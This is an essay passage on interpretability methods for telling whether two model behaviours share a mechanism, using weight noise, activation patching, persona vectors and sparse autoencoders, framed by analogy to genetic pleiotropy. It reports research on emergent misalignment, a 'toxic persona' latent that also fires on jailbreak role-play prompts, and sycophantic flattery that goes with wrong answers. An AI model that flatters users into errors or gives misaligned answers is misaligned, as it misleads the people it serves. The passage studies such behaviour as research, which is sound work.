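Noise in proportion to each weight's size comes closer to measuring that reliance:

| Training data | Correlation, equal noise in every weight | Correlation, noise proportional to each weight |
|---|---|---|
| Both behaviours, always together | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Behaviour 1, with no information about behaviour 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Behaviour 1, with behaviour 2 always absent | 0.50 | 0.32 |

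*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) uses proportional noise for a different reason, to weaken a model gradually and trace a smooth curve of its decline. This is harder to do by switching units off or deleting connections.

This experiment is much easier with networks than with organisms. The copies are identical at the start, the researcher knows every change exactly, and replicates take only computing time. The standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.10 with the 94 lines used in the yeast experiment, and would be 0.01 with 10,000 network copies.

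### Removing general damage

A network with too much noise added to its weights produces gibberish and fails every test. If some noisy copies of a network are closer to producing gibberish than others, scores on different tests will be correlated across the copies, even if the behaviours tested share nothing more specific than the ability to write a sentence. Lethal mutations cause the same problem when geneticists count how many traits a gene affects.

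*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that moving a model's weights in a random direction hardly changed its abilities at first, but then all of them suddenly collapsed. The amount of change needed to cause a collapse differed between abilities. In Llama and Qwen models, safe behaviour survived about as much change as basic language ability did, but in Mistral it failed after considerably less. A test that adds too little noise may therefore find no effect, and one that adds too much will measure only the general collapse.

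Subtracting each copy's average score from all its scores doesn't fully remove general damage, because some tasks are more fragile than others. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) compared four kinds of random damage, including noise and the removal of layers. The tasks most impaired by one kind also tended to be most impaired by the others, with median correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 in three models. The fragile tasks' scores would therefore still rise and fall together after the subtraction. The subtraction also creates correlations. If seven unrelated tasks had equal variance, it would give each pair a correlation of −0.17.

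A better method is to measure the damage separately, for example by how well each copy predicts ordinary text, and estimate how sensitive each behaviour is to it. Suppose damage has a standard deviation of 1 across the copies, and each unit lowers behaviour 1 by 4 points and behaviour 2 by 3. Separate causes add variation with a standard deviation of 3 points to behaviour 1 and 4 points to behaviour 2. The covariance is 4 × 3 = 12 and both behaviours have a standard deviation of 5, so their correlation is 0.48 without any specific link between them. Adjusting for the damage reduces the correlation to zero, but if the measure captures only three-quarters of the variance in damage, a correlation of 0.19 remains.

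Holding text prediction constant will also hide part of a real shared mechanism if two behaviours share a component that matters for predicting text.

Networks allow another correction that genetics does not, because nobody can produce the mirror image of a mutation. A researcher can add a set of random changes to one copy of a network and subtract the same changes from another. Suppose the changes raise a behaviour by 2 points when added and lower it by 2 when subtracted, while general damage lowers it by 6 either way. The two copies then change by −4 and −8, and half the difference is 2. Taking half the difference removes the damage as long as it is equal in both directions, which is a reasonable assumption only for fairly small changes.

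### Five hundred changes and seven tasks

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, ran an experiment very close to this design. They added 500 sets of random noise to models from the Qwen2.5 family and scored every version on seven tasks: four in mathematics and one each in programming, story ordering and chemistry. For each task they ranked the 500 versions, then calculated the correlations between the rankings. They summarised these as

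Spectral discordance = 1 − average correlation between tasks

It is near 0 if the same versions do best on every task, and near 1 if success on one task doesn't predict success on another.

Discordance rose steadily with model size, and many changes improved one task while harming others. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, none of the changed versions of the smallest model (half a billion weights) matched the original, while 64% of the changed versions of the largest (32 billion) did at least as well as the original. Gan and Isola concluded that many of the versions close to a large pre-trained model are specialists in particular tasks. If they are right, general damage can't have dominated the scores of the large models, and the tasks depend on partly separate sets of weights.

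But unreliable scores could also make related tasks look independent. Suppose the true correlation between two tasks is 0.8, but only a quarter of the variation in each task's scores would recur with new questions. The observed correlation will be 0.2, and the discordance will rise from 0.2 to 0.8. If random perturbation changes the scores of large models less than those of small ones, the choice of questions will account for a larger share of the variation in large models' scores. Discordance will then rise with model size even if the true correlations are the same.

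Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, show how large a part chance can play. They repeated part of the work with the model OLMo-3-7B on Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The best version gained 11 points on the questions used to select it, but only 2.4 points on new ones. The top 50 versions scored 69.7% on new questions, hardly better than random versions at 69.4%. This doesn't prove that Gan and Isola's correlations are too low, because they may have used more questions for that analysis. Gan and Isola could check by splitting each task's questions in half and seeing whether the same versions do well on both halves.

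The required answer format can cause the opposite error. Three of the mathematics tests required the final answer to follow a row of hash signs. A random change that makes a model use this format more often will raise all three scores without improving its mathematics. When Gan and Isola combined the 50 best versions of a three-billion-weight model by majority vote, correct formatting contributed 19.0 points to the GSM8K score and better reasoning contributed 12.3.

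Dufour and colleagues doubt that the gains are evidence of specialists. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and tends to choose words with high scores. The researchers left the weights unchanged and added a fixed random amount to each word's logit, so each version was slightly more likely than the original to choose some words. Selecting the best versions and taking a majority vote worked about as well as it had with noisy weights. In a matched comparison, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task.

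Two behaviours can therefore change together just because both depend on the same words. A researcher looking for a deeper shared mechanism could repeat the experiment with noise added only to the logits, and check whether noise in the weights produces any correlation beyond what the logit noise produces.

The interpretation also depends on the amount of noise. At a standard deviation of 0.001, Dufour and colleagues could predict 90% of the changes in OLMo's preferred next word by treating the effects of the weight changes as additive. They could predict only 47% at 0.004 and 25% at 0.006. Gan and Isola used 0.005 to measure discordance, so their correlations may not correspond to the simple sum Σ *ab*, though they studied different models.

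### Swapping one component's activity

Adding random noise to a network can suggest that two behaviours share a mechanism, but it doesn't show where that mechanism is. Activation patching is the closest counterpart to fine mapping. An activation is the output of an internal component for a particular input. The researcher runs the network on one input, such as a question it answers with flattery, and stores the activations. The researcher then runs the network on a similar question it answers plainly, but replaces one component's activation with the stored one. If the answer becomes flattering, that component carries information that matters for flattery. To test for a shared mechanism, the researcher would patch the same component and measure both flattery and errors.

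Researchers usually report how much of the original difference the patch restores:

Recovery = (patched score − altered score) / (original score − altered score)

If the score is 10 for the original input, 0 for the altered one and 5 after patching, recovery is 50%.

The choice of altered input affects this figure. Many researchers create it by adding noise to the original input, which can damage the model's general performance. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a trigger that makes a model change language. With noise, the model produced gibberish instead of ordinary English in six out of ten test cases. If the noise lowered the altered score from 0 to −10 and the patched score stayed at 5, recovery would rise from 50% to 75%. The researchers repeated their main measurements with a neutral word in place of the trigger, and their conclusions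 about the mechanism's structure held.

Patching can also miss a component when another one does the same job, just as deleting a gene may have no effect if other genes take over.

In genetics, an experimenter who finds the right DNA letter knows what to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues tested whether this also holds for neural networks. They used causal tracing, a form of patching, to find the layers of language models that carried particular facts. They then rewrote those facts with editing methods that change the weights of chosen layers. Across several models, datasets and editing methods, the success of an edit was essentially unrelated to where tracing had located the fact. Two popular methods worked well in layers 4 to 9 even when tracing had located the fact in other layers.

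If a fact passes through layers 5, 10 and 15 on its way to the answer, patching may have its strongest effect at layer 10, but an edit at layer 5 can still change what reaches layer 10. Patching shows where information passes for a given input, while an edit changes how the network processes many inputs. So even if patching locates two behaviours in the same layer, editing that layer may not change both, and the researcher has to make the edit and measure them.

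### Directions for personality traits

Researchers often look for directions in a network's activations, because many behaviours don't correspond to a single unit. The activations at each layer form a long list of numbers, and a direction is a pattern of increases and decreases across that list. Steering means adding this pattern to the activations while the model runs.

Chen and colleagues' persona vectors, from 2025, are directions for personality traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), their method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. It compares activations from answers that show the trait with activations from answers that don't:

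Persona vector = mean activations with the trait − mean activations without it

Adding a multiple of the vector strengthens the trait, and subtracting it suppresses the trait, even when the trait appeared after fine-tuning. Researchers can also monitor how strongly a model's activations point along the vector.

If the vectors for two traits are similar, the traits may share a mechanism. But a difference in means reflects everything that differs between the two groups of answers. Take the 1,000 answers from the previous section, in which 90% of the flattering answers were wrong, compared with 10% of the others. Suppose flattery and error correspond to two separate directions, *f* and *e*, at right angles to each other and of equal length. The flattery vector will be *f* + 0.8*e*, because the flattering answers also contain 80 percentage points more errors. The error vector will be *e* + 0.8*f*.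 The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 0 at right angles and 1 if they are the same. For these two vectors it is

2 × 0.8 / (1 + 0.8²) = 0.98

The two vectors are almost identical even though the underlying directions are unrelated. The same formula describes how assortative mating inflates estimates of genetic correlations. Similar directions are therefore not enough to show a shared mechanism, just as statistical pleiotropy is not enough to show a shared variant.

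Steering with a mixed vector can't show whether two behaviours share a mechanism. Adding *f* + 0.8*e* will make the model more flattering and more often wrong, even if the two behaviours have separate mechanisms. Yeast geneticists face the same difficulty when they swap a whole gene that may contain two variants. The researcher first needs a cleaner vector, from flattering and plain answers that are wrong equally often, which in this example is *f*. If adding *f* raises only flattery, the mechanisms are at least partly separate. If it raises both flattery and errors, the behaviours share a mechanism or one leads to the other, as when a model makes mistakes because it agrees with whatever the user believes.

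Steering experiments also need a control for general damage, because adding a large vector in any direction can disrupt a model. Steering with a random vector of the same length would show how much of the change in both behaviours comes from disruption alone.

### One character behind many bad answers

Researchers have to name a trait before they can derive a persona vector for it. A sparse autoencoder instead produces a list of directions that they can interpret afterwards. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild another network's activations by adding up a few directions from a long list for each input. Each direction is called a latent, and researchers work out what it represents from the inputs that activate it.

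Wang and colleagues used this method to find the direction that they linked to emergent misalignment. They ranked latents by how strongly each could steer the original model towards misaligned answers, and latent number 10 ranked first. In pre-training text, it activated most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also activated on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, and most strongly on those in which the model is told to play a different character. The researchers therefore called it the "toxic persona" latent.

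Activating one latent in the original model produced misaligned answers, which is better evidence for a shared mechanism than two similar vectors would be. But the direction could still mix several things that usually occur together in text, such as rudeness and bad advice. Researchers choose the number of latents, and using more might split the toxic persona into separate traits. Activating a latent also shows only that it is sufficient to cause misalignment. To find out whether a misaligned model depends on it, researchers have to suppress it in that model and check whether each kind of harmful answer becomes rarer and whether unrelated abilities get worse.

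Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, show how far the two kinds of evidence can diverge. They fine-tuned 18 language models with LoRA, a low-compute method that adds a small set of weight changes. They then separated the effect into a part that varied with the input and a constant part, which amounts to adding a fixed direction.

| What the models learned | Gain kept with only the constant part | Gain kept without the constant part |
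|---|---|---|
| 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks | 85% | 61% |
| 4 traits, such as a language or persona | 88% | 33% |

On the tasks, either part alone could produce most of the gain, so a direction that is sufficient for a behaviour need not be necessary for it. How much of the gain remained also depended on how the researchers removed the constant part. Two other methods left 84% and 75% of the gain on the tasks, instead of 61%.

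Gröger and colleagues conclude that the original model already has most of the abilities and that the fixed direction activates them. On this view, a direction is more like a gene that switches other genes on than like the genes it switches on. Two behaviours could therefore share a direction but few of the mechanisms it activates, or have separate directions that activate mostly the same mechanisms.

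Their controls also show why a cosine should be compared with a suitable random baseline rather than with zero. Even LoRA changes with random weights moved different inputs in much the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.84 on the tasks, so a high cosine may reflect how a network's activations are arranged in general. The random changes had a cosine of only 0.06 with a fixed direction that the researchers had trained for the task, compared with 0.64 for trained LoRA changes.

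### Almost every weight affects almost every output

In a network, researchers can calculate, almost exactly and without noise, how a tiny change in any weight would alter any output. They can therefore test the strong form of universal pleiotropy, which critics called untestable in organisms. That hypothesis sometimes fails, for example when a weight feeds into a unit that outputs zero for a particular input. But each output depends on a long chain of sums and products, so most weights affect most outputs at least slightly.

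This makes counting the affected outputs nearly useless, and effect sizes are more informative. Dufour and colleagues added noise to one component at a time in the first block of a model with 1.5 billion weights. Every component they tried changed the Countdown scores, but the standard deviation of the scores across noisy versions ranged from 1.4 points for some components to 3.6 for another.

Le Nagard, Chao and Tenaillon (2011), in *The emergence of complexity and restricted pleiotropy in adapting networks*, used a measure that needs no threshold. They treated a small network's outputs for 100 different inputs as 100 traits. For each weight, they calculated the average squared change that random mutations caused in each output, and then

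Pleiotropy = 100 / (1 + CV²)

where CV is the standard deviation of the 100 squared changes divided by their mean. A weight that affects every output equally scores 100, and one that affects three outputs equally and no others scores 3. If a weight changes all 100 outputs, but changes five of them ten times as much as the rest, it scores about 7.

The researchers evolved their networks instead of training them by gradient descent. In each generation, every network in a population of 500 had a 1% chance of a random change to one weight, and networks whose outputs fitted a target curve better left more offspring. The networks had 4 to 19 units, and some target curves had more bends than others. Many populations evolved for 10 million generations.

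Le Nagard and colleagues also applied a version of the mutation-accumulation test. They gave each evolved network 1,000 separate random mutations, recorded the changes in all 100 outputs, and estimated how many independent dimensions those changes had. Networks adapted to more complicated curves changed along more dimensions and had lower pleiotropy.

Pleiotropy fell as the networks adapted. In one set of 19-unit networks, none reached 40% of the maximum fitness until its average pleiotropy had dropped below 45. Mutations that move the whole curve at once are useful at first, but fitting one bend without spoiling another requires mutations with more limited effects. Of 1,368 evolved networks, 1,296 were significantly more modular than networks with randomly rearranged links between weights and outputs. The researchers cautioned that the statistics of this comparison need more work.

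The result shows how modular effects can emerge in a system where nearly everything is connected, because selection can make most of the connections' effects small without removing the connections. But the 100 traits were points along a single curve, where neighbouring points tend to move together, so a score of 45 doesn't mean that a weight affected 45 separate abilities. The networks also had 19 units and evolved by random mutation, so we can't infer from them what gradient descent does to billions of weights.
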